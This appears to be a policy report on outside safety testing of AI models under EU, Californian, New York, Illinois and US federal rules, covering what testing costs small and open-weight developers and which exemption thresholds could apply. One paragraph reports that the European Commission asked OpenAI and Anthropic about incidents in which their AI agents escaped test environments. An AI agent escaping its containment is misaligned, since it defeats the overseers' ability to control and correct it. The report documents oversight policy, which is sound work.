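Measure 3.5 of the code requires developers to keep gathering information about a model after it is on the market. They must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable released version, its written reasoning where available, and the version with the fewest safeguards. Models that count as similarly safe or safer are exempt from this access rule too.

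Publishing the weights is one accepted way to provide access, so an open-weight developer meets much of the requirement by releasing the model. The developer may still need to share a separate internal version without safeguards. The other monitoring methods are examples to choose from. Some, such as logging requests, suit a company that runs its own service. A university group with no service could use methods such as user feedback, rewards for finding faults, community tests, and searches of public forums and code repositories for signs of misuse.

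The measure also closely resembles the safe harbours that Klyman and colleagues proposed. A developer may not retaliate, by legal or technical means, against an independent evaluator who tests the model and publishes the results. In exchange, the evaluator must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use findings as threats. The evaluator must also follow the developer's disclosure procedure, which normally cannot delay publication for more than 30 business days.

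This protects researchers more than the terms of service that Klyman and colleagues examined. But the developer publishes the criteria for selecting these evaluators and assesses their applications. The measure requires the developer to give access but doesn't require anyone to run a test.

### What small firms get

Small and medium-sized companies, and the somewhat larger "small mid-caps", can send the AI Office a less detailed model report. They may also contact the office about Appendix 3.5 and Measure 3.5, and the office "may provide support or resources". The code does not guarantee funding, cap fees or exempt small firms from outside testing because of their size.

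Firms that fine-tune someone else's model do not automatically take on its developer's duties, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains.

Wilson Sonsini (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For companies with turnover below €500 million, the limit is therefore €15 million. A start-up with €2 million in annual turnover could in theory be fined more than seven times that amount. The Commission would have to consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, so an actual fine could be far lower.

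### Enforcement since August 2026

The European Commission gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, obtain access to a model, require safety measures, fine the developer, and have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission still describes technical discussions with developers as the first tool of choice, with the formal powers for cases where discussions are not enough.

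The most useful power for open weights may be the Commission's ability to keep a model off the market before release. The regulation on how the Commission conducts evaluations and cases, contained in Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), allows this as one of the interim measures the Commission can order in an urgent case before it opens formal proceedings. To order them, the Commission needs initial evidence of a breach and a risk of serious harm. It can also demand the weights, the source code and any access that the developer's employees have. It would depend largely on the developer's report and the outside evaluators to learn of a problem in time.

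The first formal requests for information went out in August, but sources give different dates. Mondaq gives 29 August, which cannot be right because Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported on the requests on 26 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. His firm represents developers before the EU authorities, so it has a commercial interest in the subject but also first-hand knowledge of the requests. The Commission confirmed them publicly on 1 September, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

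The legal form of the requests has also caused confusion. Mätzler reports that the AI Office titled them "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that a company may decline to answer a "simple" request about an AI system. But developers of general-purpose models must answer whatever the request is titled, because *Article 91* (European Commission) provides that the developer "shall supply the information requested". Mondaq adds that a developer who ignores a request, or answers it misleadingly, risks the same maximum fine as for other breaches. The requests do not in themselves open an investigation.

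More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received the requests. Virkkunen later said that about ten developers of the most advanced models had been asked about safety and about 20 companies about copyright, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko*. Mondaq counts more than 30 in the copyright group alone, but Virkkunen's figures fit the reported total better. She named OpenAI and Anthropic among the recipients and said that Chinese companies had also received requests.

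The safety questions covered monitoring after release and external evaluations. TVN24 reported that the Commission enclosed guidance on how these evaluations should work. The office is therefore already checking this part of the code while it refines its criteria for evaluators.

On Friday 6 November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their AI agents had escaped test environments, asking how many there had been and which had occurred in Europe. Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that the Commission had learned of some from the press and lacked an overall picture. ECO reported on 9 November that the AI Office was still analysing the first round of replies. Virkkunen mentioned investigations only as a possible next step.

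The EU AI Office may struggle to keep up. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The EU postponed other parts of the AI Act, but not these powers.

### Can a developer point to a riskier rival?

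Some companies' safety frameworks contain "marginal-risk" clauses, which let a company relax its limits if a competitor has already released something comparably dangerous. The AI Office discussed these clauses with signatories of the code on 17 July 2026. The office accepted them only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. Digital Magazin adds that the office wants strict evidence and procedures but has not settled on a method for judging companies' marginal-risk claims.

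The discussion concerned competition between developers and did not single out open weights, but it is relevant to the argument that a release adds little risk because a similar model can already be downloaded. Under the AI Office's reading, a developer could not routinely rely on that argument. The rule on similarly safe models also weighs against it, because the comparison it allows is with a model whose risks are acceptable. Showing that a new model is no worse than a dangerous one does not show that its risks are acceptable.

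This is stricter than OpenAI's approach to gpt-oss, which weighed a comparison with existing open-weight models alongside the company's own High threshold.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53 in California

California came close to requiring outside audits in 2024. Its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of over $100 million, and some expensive fine-tuned versions. From 2026, each developer would have had to hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance with the law. The auditor would have examined the developer's safety protocol and how the developer followed it, but would not necessarily have tested the model.

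Developers of open-weight models worried that the bill would require them to be able to shut a model down, and legislators limited this requirement to copies under the developer's control. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous.

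A year later he signed SB 53, which keeps the 10^26 compute threshold but relies on disclosure. Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must summarise their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved, but they don't have to hire any. Smaller companies above the compute threshold must publish basic facts about each model and report critical safety incidents. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

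SB 53 does not exempt open-weight models. Its definition of catastrophic risk sets a baseline relevant to open release by excluding information that people can already find in substantially similar form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. A developer may therefore discount information that a search engine would readily turn up, but not information available only from a rival's model. This rules out the most lenient comparisons, at least for information, but it matters less than it might because the law attaches no required test or pass mark to the definition.

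Two other Californian bills dealt with the people who check AI models, but neither would have required developers to submit a model for testing. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify models, and given some protection from lawsuits to developers who chose to obtain a certificate. AB 1405 would have set up a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct.

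### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act largely follows SB 53 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers must publish how they manage severe risks and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Act does not require outside testing and has no general exemption for open weights.

Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits, starting in 2028, of developers with more than $500 million in revenue. These audits would give an outsider regular access to a company's practices, which neither California nor New York guarantees. An auditor could discover, for example, that a developer had promised worst-case tests of its open-weight models but never run them.

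Yearly audits are not timed to model releases, and a company may release several models between two audits. Unless the auditor also tests each model before release, the auditor will mostly find mistakes that can no longer be reversed. Open-weight models published before 2028 will come out before the first audit.

The revenue threshold protects small developers almost completely. If a start-up with 30 employees trained an open-weight model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, EU law would presume that the model poses systemic risk, and the start-up would have to evaluate it. If the start-up signed the code, it would also need an outside evaluator or a valid exception. The model would fall below California's compute threshold, and the start-up's low revenue would exempt it from New York's main duties and the Illinois audits.

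Even leading models can fall below the American compute threshold. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5 works out to roughly 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the EU's presumption threshold but below California's. California's law would still apply to OpenAI if it had trained another model above the state's threshold, but some of the law's duties apply only to models that themselves exceed 10^26 FLOP.

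### The federal review

Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, established a voluntary federal review of advanced models. Open-weight models are reportedly exempt, so the review would cover only models that developers can still correct after release.

The government has not published the framework for the review, so outsiders cannot check how it defines an open-weight model or how it treats a company that first sells access to a closed model and publishes the weights six months later. It is also unclear whether an open-weight developer may ask for a review anyway, which a small company without its own biology experts might want. The administration has also stopped CAISSI from publishing its assessments, so the public may not see the results of reviews either.

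Several proposals for mandatory checks are before Congress, including the House bill from Representative Trahan's office. For now, the broadest federal commitment to outside scrutiny is the White House accord of September 2026, which is voluntary. The accord accepts either an auditor or an evaluator, so a company could honour it by having its internal controls audited, without giving anyone a model to test.

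Two of the signatories, Meta and Nvidia, have published open-weight models. No Chinese company signed, and neither did any small developer.

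## What does testing cost, and why does it weigh more on small developers?

Developers and evaluators rarely publish what their safety tests cost. The public figures come from academic benchmark projects, a non-profit's tax filing, government budgets and one think tank's estimate, and most cover something broader or narrower than a test for dangerous abilities. A short automated test can cost less than a dollar to run, while a thorough examination by specialists probably costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more.

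### Computing

Computing is the best-documented cost. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks (standard sets of tasks). The tasks covered coding, web browsing, science and customer service but not cybersecurity, so the total is only a guide to the cost of testing for dangerous abilities. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of running one agent through eight benchmarks at roughly $800.

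*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on Hugging Face's site, lists what a single evaluation costs on a range of benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What the model does | Cost of one evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 data-analysis tasks | $0.19 to $77 |
| GAIA | Questions that need web searches and reasoning | $7.80 to $2,829 |
| RE-Bench | Seven AI research engineering tasks | $140 to $840 |
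| MLE-Bench | 75 machine-learning competitions | About $5,500 |
| PaperBench | Rebuilding the results of 20 AI papers | About $9,500 |

The last three measure skill at AI research, which is close to one of the four dangers in Anthropic's framework. The ranges are wide because the cost depends on the model and on the software around it. On a web-browsing benchmark, one agent scored 40% for $1,577 and another scored 42% for $171. A regulator that specified the tools for a test could therefore change the cost ninefold without learning much more.

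Most of these prices cover one attempt at each task, but models perform differently from one attempt to the next. Eight attempts would raise the leaderboard's $40,000 to about $320,000, according to the same article. Safety testers have a particular reason to repeat runs, because an attacker who can keep trying may need only one success.

To cut costs, researchers can shrink some question sets by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank models in nearly the same order, but for agent tests the saving is only a factor of 2 to 3.5. *EarlyEval* (2026) proposes stopping an agent's run once its outcome looks predictable. It cites a software benchmark that costs more than $2,200 to run once with the most expensive of three leading models. These shortcuts suit leaderboards better than safety tests. A correct ranking does not show whether a model exceeds a legal limit, and stopping a run early could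 miss a rare, unexpected success, which may be the result that matters for safety.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of five to ten a year between April 2024 and November 2025. Over the same period, the cost of running the best model of the day on those benchmarks rose by a factor of three to 18 a year, because newer models are larger and reason at greater length. The average cost of running one coding benchmark stayed roughly level, but some models cost thousands of dollars to test on it, which Gundlach and colleagues think strains small academic groups. A small developer whose model trails the best should pay less for computing than the leaders. It would lose some of this saving if the regulator raised the required computing budget as attackers' computing became cheaper.

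Open-weight models also need tests of what attackers could turn them into, and the cost of these tests varies enormously. The longest attack by O'Brien and colleagues on their filtered models took about 17 hours on two high-end processors. That is about $85 at $2.50 per processor-hour, the rate the Hugging Face article uses. But their models were small. For OpenAI's gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with a computing budget of at least a million dollars, and matching that attacker could cost a tester as much. OpenAI has not published what its own tests cost.

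### Specialists, human trials and secure facilities

METR's tax filing is the clearest evidence of what specialists cost. The non-profit spent $8.2 million in 2024, about half of it on pay, according to its ProPublica page, *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. The filing lists technical staff who earned between roughly $145,000 and $244,000 from METR, and some received further pay from a related organisation. The total understates the cost of testing because AI companies give METR model access and tokens that it would otherwise have to buy.

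Apollo's deep examination inside OpenAI amounts to two person-years of work. At METR's 2024 rates, the pay would be $290,000 to $490,000. If pay is half of all spending, as it was at METR, the full cost would be roughly $600,000 to $1 million. The companies have not published the actual cost.

Two other budgets are harder to turn into a price for testing. UK AISI has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, or less than £660,000 each, but the money also pays for research into safeguards and other work. AVERI, a non-profit founded by Miles Brundage to promote independent audits, was seeking $13 million to cover 14 staff, or about $930,000 each, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. The article does not give the period the money would cover.

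Human trials need participants as well as specialists. The Boston trial by Hong and colleagues took more than 22,000 hours of participants' time. Its total cost is not public, but at an illustrative $25 an hour, participants' pay alone would come to more than $550,000, before any spending on laboratories, materials or researchers. No start-up could reasonably repeat such a trial for each model.

Secure facilities have no public price either. A realistic cyber test needs isolated networks and people to monitor them, and a biological test may need staff with security clearance. Government institutes already have some of these resources, but their published budgets do not list them separately. A private evaluator would have to recover the cost from its clients or donors, and a small developer running its own practice tests would have to build or rent something similar.

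### Legal work and the EU estimates

A developer also needs lawyers to negotiate the contract with the evaluator, protect confidential material and check that a dangerous test is lawful. It then has to document the results for a regulator. There is no public estimate of these costs alone for a general-purpose model.

*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites two estimates of the cost of complying with the EU AI Act: up to 17% of the cost of an AI system, and up to €400,000 for some types of system. Both are for finished AI products, such as software that screens job applicants, which the Act classes as high-risk. The makers of these products have different duties from the developers of the underlying models. Neither estimate includes tests of whether a model can help with weapons or cyberattacks, so neither shows what it costs to test a model for safety.

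The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost for general-purpose models under a demanding European Parliament draft, which differs from the final law. The think tank, which wanted stricter rules than the negotiators were considering, concluded that compliance would cost a negligible share of what developers invest: 1.34% for a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and 0.07% for one trained with 10^26.

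Those totals include €360,000 for documentation and quality management, an amount The Future Society took largely from the European Commission's estimates for high-risk systems. Without it, the cost of evaluation looks like this:

| | Model trained with 10^24 FLOP | Model trained with 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Total investment | €60.7 million | €1,992.5 million |
| Developer's own extra evaluation | €362,500 | €644,042 |
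| Outside evaluation | €101,162 | €410,201 |
| Evaluation as a share of investment | 0.76% | 0.05% |

The larger model takes about 33 times the investment of the smaller one, but its evaluation costs only slightly more than twice as much. Evaluation's share of investment is therefore about 14 times higher for the smaller model, even in an estimate its publisher used to argue that the burden was negligible.

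The estimate probably also understates the burden on a start-up. The Future Society counted the purchase of chips as part of a developer's investment. It also included €41.4 million for a year's labour, a figure it derived from OpenAI's spending and applied to models of every size. A start-up may rent its chips and pay a far smaller team. If it invested a total of €5 million, the same evaluation would cost about 9% of that. The price of outside evaluation is also uncertain, because The Future Society assumed a mature market with routine procedures, which does not yet exist. However, some of its other assumptions raise the estimate, such as San Francisco salaries and a second outside evaluation after the developer fails the first.

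The company-wide audit that Brundage and colleagues propose would probably cost more than one of these outside evaluations, because auditors would examine the company's computing hardware, information security and governance as well as the model. A small developer with one model would get less from such an audit than a large company with many teams and products.

### Why the same bill weighs more

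Testing weighs more on small developers because of costs that stay roughly the same whatever the size of the company. The table below shows two hypothetical tests. The $2 million test might combine fine-tuning attacks with months of specialist work, and the $100,000 test is close to The Future Society's figure for the cheapest outside evaluation.

| Training budget | $2 million test | $100,000 test |
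|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 40% | 2% |
| $100 million | 2% | 0.1% |
| $1 billion | 0.2% | 0.01% |

The cheaper test would take 2% of a $5 million budget, the same share that the more expensive test would take of a $100 million budget. A start-up with $5 million could probably absorb 2%, but the more expensive test would take 40%, and the start-up would have to raise much more money, train a much smaller model or give up. Whether testing would drive small developers out therefore depends heavily on which test the law requires.

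Part of the cost of a real test varies with the model. Smaller models are cheaper to run, and a model that fails easy tasks may not need the hardest ones, so a cheap first screen could save small developers a lot of money. But an evaluator has to learn how each model works, write up its results and protect its test environment whether the client is OpenAI or a team of ten.

Large companies also spread the cost over more models. A company that has hired testers and written procedures can use both again for its next release, while a start-up with a single model has to recover the whole cost from that model. The start-up may also have nobody free to answer an evaluator's questions, and Bommasani and colleagues note that small companies may lack the personnel to comply with legal obligations. Public tools can reduce some of this work. Kapoor and colleagues report that setting up a single benchmark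 could take one person a week, and that the shared software they built cut this to hours. UK AISI also gives away a testing toolkit called Inspect.

Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) argues that a well-funded laboratory can handle mandatory testing more easily than a small open-source team. The law firm uses open-weight models in its own practice, so it has an interest in keeping them available. Anthropic, which would be one of the well-funded laboratories, warned in 2024 that industry-led consortia tend to favour rules that impose high compliance costs on companies of every size, which suits larger businesses.

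### Repeat tests

A developer may have to pay for the same kind of test several times. With four releases a year, it would pay $400,000 annually for the $100,000 test, although a law that exempted small updates would reduce this. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. Published weights do not change, so an open-weight developer avoids part of this problem but may still have to retest as attack methods improve.

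Some tests have to be repeated because the test itself was faulty. Kapoor and colleagues had already spent a significant amount when they discovered that one of their agents had access to data it should not have seen, and they had to discard its results. A large company can easily pay for a rerun, but a start-up that has budgeted for one test may not be able to. The start-up's contract with the evaluator should specify who pays if the evaluator made the mistake.

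### Delay

Delay costs money even when the test is free. If open-weight models trail the best closed models by about four months, a 30-day review required only of open-weight developers would increase the lag to about five months. If closed models had to wait too, the lag might not change, but open-weight developers would still lose a month against companies the law doesn't cover, including foreign ones.

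Falling prices give a rough idea of what that month's delay costs. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that prices fall five- to tenfold per year, or about 13% to 17% a month. A start-up that waited 30 days would therefore launch when rivals were selling the same performance for around 15% less. It would also have to keep paying its staff, which for 30 employees at $15,000 a month each comes to $450,000, more than four times the price of the cheaper test. A large company has other models to sell in the meantime and can move its staff to other projects.

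This overstates the loss if the developer can use the waiting time to write documentation or prepare its launch. Evaluators can also begin on an early version, as long as they repeat the main tests on the final weights. A fixed deadline for the evaluator would also help small developers, since they could plan the launch and arrange funding around it. An open-ended review would be much harder on them, even if it took the same month on average.

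### Finding a qualified tester

A developer that can pay for a test can't always get one. METR, for example, takes no money from AI companies, so a start-up can't buy a place in its schedule. It has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, none of which is small. Working with these companies is a sensible use of scarce staff because they build some of the most capable models, but other developers have to find another tester.

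The supply of testers also grows slowly. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, has written that fundraising limits its hiring to some degree, especially given what AI companies now pay. A testing law would increase demand at once, but training new evaluators takes time. Brundage and colleagues write that increasing the supply of auditors without lowering quality is among the field's most urgent challenges.

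Even a modest shortage of evaluators would cause delays that grow over time. If evaluators could complete 40 full tests a year and developers submitted 50, the backlog would reach 20 after two years, and a new applicant would wait six months. Commercial evaluators would probably serve their regular clients first, so a start-up with one model could wait longer. The EU's code has an exception for developers that find no evaluator, which would let them launch despite such a queue, but without the outside test.

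### What happened in other fields

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, shows how compliance costs can shrink a market of small producers. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. They found that GDPR led about a third of available apps to leave the store, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. They estimated that in the long run GDPR would reduce the benefit consumers get from apps by about a third, not counting any gain in privacy.

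An app can cost very little to make, and many earn almost nothing, so even a small new cost can lead a developer to drop one. A company that has spent millions on training a model is less likely to abandon it over a $100,000 test. The comparison with apps fits the hundreds of thousands of altered models on Hugging Face much better. If everyone who fine-tuned a model had to commission a test, many would quite likely withdraw their models, as developers withdrew apps from the app store. The data protection law also applied to nearly every app that handled personal data, whereas the testing laws under discussion mostly apply to the most capable models or the richest companies.

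European medical-device law offers a closer parallel to the shortage of testers. Since May 2021, stricter rules have required makers of most devices above the lowest risk class to get a certificate from an approved testing body, known as a notified body. By October 2022 these bodies had received 8,120 applications and issued 1,990 certificates, according to the European Commission's January 2023 proposal to extend the deadlines. The Commission blamed a shortage of capacity and poor preparation by manufacturers. In March 2023 the EU gave makers of many devices already on the market until the end of 2027 or 2028 to comply.

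A law for advanced AI models would create far fewer applications. RAND counted only 37 open-weight model families over 16 months, and some of those would fall below any sensible threshold. But there are also few AI evaluators, and they have less established practice to draw on. The European remedy would also work less well for open weights. Many of the devices had been in use for years under older certificates, so regulators had some evidence about their safety during the wait. A new open-weight model has no such record, and if it is released before a tester is available, nobody can recall it later.

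Fees can vary with a company's size while the safety standard stays the same, as they do in American medical device regulation. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charged $540,783 in fiscal 2025 to review the most demanding type of device application. Companies with no more than $100 million in annual sales could pay a quarter of that, $135,196, and those with no more than $30 million could get the fee waived for their first such application.

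The discount applies only to the agency's review. The manufacturer still has to pay for the studies that show the device is safe and effective, and these can cost far more than the fee. A similar discount for AI developers would help a great deal if a government institute ran the whole test, but much less if the developer had to hire an evaluator and the government only read the report.

### Could small developers gain from a trusted result?

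In theory, an unknown company has more to gain from an independent test than a well-known company does. A bank choosing between models from OpenAI and a start-up may trust OpenAI's name but know nothing about the start-up. A credible outside result would give the bank a reason to consider the start-up's model if it is cheaper or more suitable. According to The Decoder, Brundage believes market pressure could push AI companies towards audits, for example if large businesses required an audit before buying or insurers demanded one.

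This demand is still largely hypothetical. AVERI's funders include the AI Underwriting Company, whose business would benefit if insurers began to rely on audits. AVERI has raised $7.5 million, so some people want independent audits enough to donate, but donations are little evidence of what customers would pay. METR's filing lists no income from services, but this is a result of its funding policy and not evidence that demand is lacking. Nobody appears to have measured whether a small AI developer won customers or investors because its model passed an outside safety test.

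Some customers do need documented models. Mishcon de Reya reports that it and others in its industry use open-weight models where data cannot leave the building, or where a regulator or court may ask for an audit trail. An independent report could make such a model easier to approve. But these customers may care more about accuracy and data protection than about whether the model could help someone build a weapon, so a test for dangerous abilities would cover only part of what they need to know.

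Open release also makes it harder for a developer to profit from a good test result. A company with a closed model collects the payment when it gains a customer, but a bank that chooses an open-weight model may download the weights for free or pay a cloud company to run them. If the developer received 10% of the extra spending that a good result brought in, customers would have to spend an extra $20 million to cover a $2 million test. A university group that gives its model away would recover none of the test's cost from users, though a trusted result might help it win its next research grant.

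## How could the duty be kept off small developers?

A law can exempt small developers from testing or make the test cheaper for them. An exemption leaves some models untested, whereas a subsidy gets the model tested and passes the bill to someone else. Three invented developers show how the options differ:

- **A university group** trains a model from scratch with 2 × 10^22 FLOP, far below the frontier, and publishes the weights. It has no sales.
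- **A contract-drafting start-up** fine-tunes an open-weight model that another company trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The fine-tuning takes 10^21 FLOP, and the start-up earns $2 million a year.
- **A near-frontier company** with 30 employees and $20 million in annual revenue trains its own model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, about as much as Epoch AI estimates for Kimi K2.5. The model is a few months behind the best closed ones, and the company plans to publish the weights.

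A good rule would leave the university alone, ask little of the start-up and get the near-frontier company's model tested.

### Compute thresholds and how they age

A compute threshold exempts every model trained with fewer than a set number of operations. Developers can estimate how many operations they will use before training, so they know early whether the law applies. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would exempt the university and the start-up, but also the near-frontier company. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) calls a threshold based only on operations both too broad and too narrow. Such a threshold covers a developer who uses a lot of compute to train a mediocre model, and misses one who trains a dangerous model efficiently.

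The second problem gets worse each year, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computing:

compute needed after *t* years = compute needed today ÷ (annual factor)^*t*

An ability that took 10^25 FLOP takes about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP after two years if the compute needed falls threefold a year, and about 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP if it falls sixfold a year.

Estimates of the annual factor vary widely. Anson Ho and colleagues, most of them at Epoch AI, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given performance in language models had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a 95% confidence interval of five to 14 months. That is a factor of about 2.8 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed that the factor was about four.

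| Annual fall in compute needed | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 5.6 × 10^24 | 3.1 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| 4-fold | 2.5 × 10^24 | 6.3 × 10^23 | 1.6 × 10^23 |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^22 |

These estimates may not apply equally to all developers. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, which leaves out gains from the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Developers can also save compute through distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Anthropic, whose models are a target for distillation, describes it as much more compute-efficient than training from scratch. However, Gundlach and colleagues reported in 2025 that much of the measured progress appears only in large training runs, so small models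 have improved more slowly than the averages suggest.

If a processor that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second rents for $2.50 an hour, 10^25 FLOP would cost about $17 million. Two years later, even if computing got no cheaper, a model with the same ability would cost about $1.9 million at the threefold rate or $480,000 at the sixfold rate, either of which a university could afford.

If the regulator leaves the threshold alone, more and more dangerous models will fall below it, but if it lowers the threshold to keep up, the duty will start to cover universities and start-ups. Anthropic wants a government agency to review the criteria at least once a year. At the threefold rate, a threshold that was right at one annual review would be three times too high by the next. Bommasani and colleagues consider thresholds imperfect but often necessary, and want policymakers to be able to replace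 the metric as well as update the number.

### Training cost and revenue

A training-cost threshold exempts models that cost less than a set amount to train. It reflects a developer's ability to pay for a test better than a compute threshold does, since a company that spent $100 million on training can probably afford one. But it goes out of date sooner, because the price of computing falls as well as the amount needed. If the compute needed fell threefold a year and its price fell by a quarter, the cost of training a model with a given ability would fall fourfold a year, from $17 million to about $1.1 million in two years. The near-frontier company's final training run would cost about $10 million at the prices above, so a $100 million threshold would easily exempt it.

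Developers can also dispute what counts as a training cost, because a company may own its chips, get a discount from an investor or leave out failed runs. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill that would let the government shut down some AI systems, avoids part of this problem by pricing all computing at US cloud rates, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

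A revenue threshold is simple to apply and exempts the developers who would find it hardest to pay for testing. At $500 million, it would exempt all three developers. That is the wrong result for the near-frontier company, because its revenue does not affect what people could do with its model. Revenue is a particularly poor guide for open weights, since a developer may earn almost nothing from giving away a model that millions of people use.

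The timing of a revenue test can create another gap. The kill-switch bill applies only if an operator earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. A testing law with the same condition would never apply before a system's first release, because a new system has no earlier revenue.

Anthropic's framework partly addresses this by also covering developers who spend over $1 billion a year on research and development. That would include a rich company with no product yet, but not a company with 30 employees. A year earlier, Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) had suggested a revenue threshold of around $100 million for a disclosure law and invited start-ups to comment on the figure. The framework raised the threshold to $500 million and added outside evaluation. A higher threshold is reasonable for a more expensive duty, but it also exempts companies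 that could afford a test. A company with $400 million in revenue would spend 0.5% of it on a $2 million test.

How a law combines its thresholds matters as much as the numbers. Under Anthropic's framework, a developer is exempt if it stays below either the compute threshold or both money thresholds. If the near-frontier company had used 2 × 10^25 FLOP, it would have exceeded the compute threshold but still been exempt because it was below both money thresholds.

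### Capability triggers

A capability trigger applies the duty to any model that reaches a set level of ability, whoever made it. It would exempt the university and cover the near-frontier company, but somebody would have to test their models first.

This first test can be cheap. Running an agent through eight standard benchmarks costs a median of roughly $800, which a university could afford. A law could also exempt general-purpose models from even this test if their training compute falls below a low floor. A floor of 10^23 FLOP would exempt the university's model, but it would also become outdated. An ability that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take less than 10^23 after about four years at the threefold rate, or two and a half at the sixfold rate.

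Screening also gives developers a reason to aim for a low score, because a low score would let them avoid a $2 million examination. A developer could lower the score by leaving the model's refusals in place, giving it poor tools or allowing it only one attempt at each task. The regulator would therefore need to specify how developers run the screen and to repeat some of the screens itself.

A more basic choice is between a relative and an absolute trigger. A relative trigger covers models close to the best available, so it rises as the best models improve. It keeps the duty on a few leading developers, but a model dangerous enough to test this year could be exempt next year despite being no safer. An absolute trigger is set at a fixed level of dangerous ability, so it tracks the danger better but covers more developers over time. At the threefold rate, an ability that costs $17 million to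 reach today would cost about $215,000 in four years, and the university's models might reach it by then.

No trigger can permanently exempt small developers and also keep covering models at a fixed level of danger, because those models get cheaper to build. A legislature can reduce this conflict by letting developers skip the full test if their model is no more dangerous than one that has already passed it, as the EU's code does. Cheap testing will still become more important as more small developers reach the trigger.

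### Exemptions for research

A research exemption depends on the developer's purpose. The EU AI Act, for example, does not apply to models developed and used solely for scientific research. Such an exemption helps the university while it keeps the model in its own laboratory. It does not help the start-up, which sells a product, or the near-frontier company, unless that company can present its release as research.

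The exemption makes much less sense once the weights are public, because people can then use the model for purposes other than the developer's. Releasing the weights only to researchers does not reliably prevent this. Meta gave its first Llama model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and somebody leaked the weights within about two weeks. A safer exemption would let researchers train and study any model without an outside test, but would require a screen before they published the weights of a model above the compute floor. A university that planted a dangerous ability in a model to study it would then not have to pay for a test to confirm that the ability was there.

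| Exemption | University group | Contract start-up | Near-frontier company | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute below 10^25 FLOP | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Ages as training becomes more efficient |
| Training cost below $100 million | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Ages faster, and costs are open to dispute |
| Revenue below $500 million | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Ignores what the model can do |
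| Ability below a capability trigger | Exempt after a cheap screen | Depends on the rule for fine-tuned models | Tested | Needs testing to find out who is covered |
| Research purpose | Exempt | Not exempt | Usually not exempt | Published weights serve any purpose |

### What the industry proposed in 2026

In summer 2026, several leading companies proposed rules that would concentrate testing on the most capable models. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all want outside scrutiny of frontier models before release. All three companies earn most of their AI revenue from closed models or products built on them, so they would benefit if the rules also applied to open-weight rivals.

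*A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which Hassabis published on 14 July, makes the clearest proposal. The test would apply to "Frontier-class" models, which a new standards body would identify by their benchmark scores. The rules could cover such models from any country, open or closed. Other models, "say from startups or academia", would be exempt. A start-up would still have to submit a model that reached the frontier, because the exemption depends on the model and not on the size of its developer.

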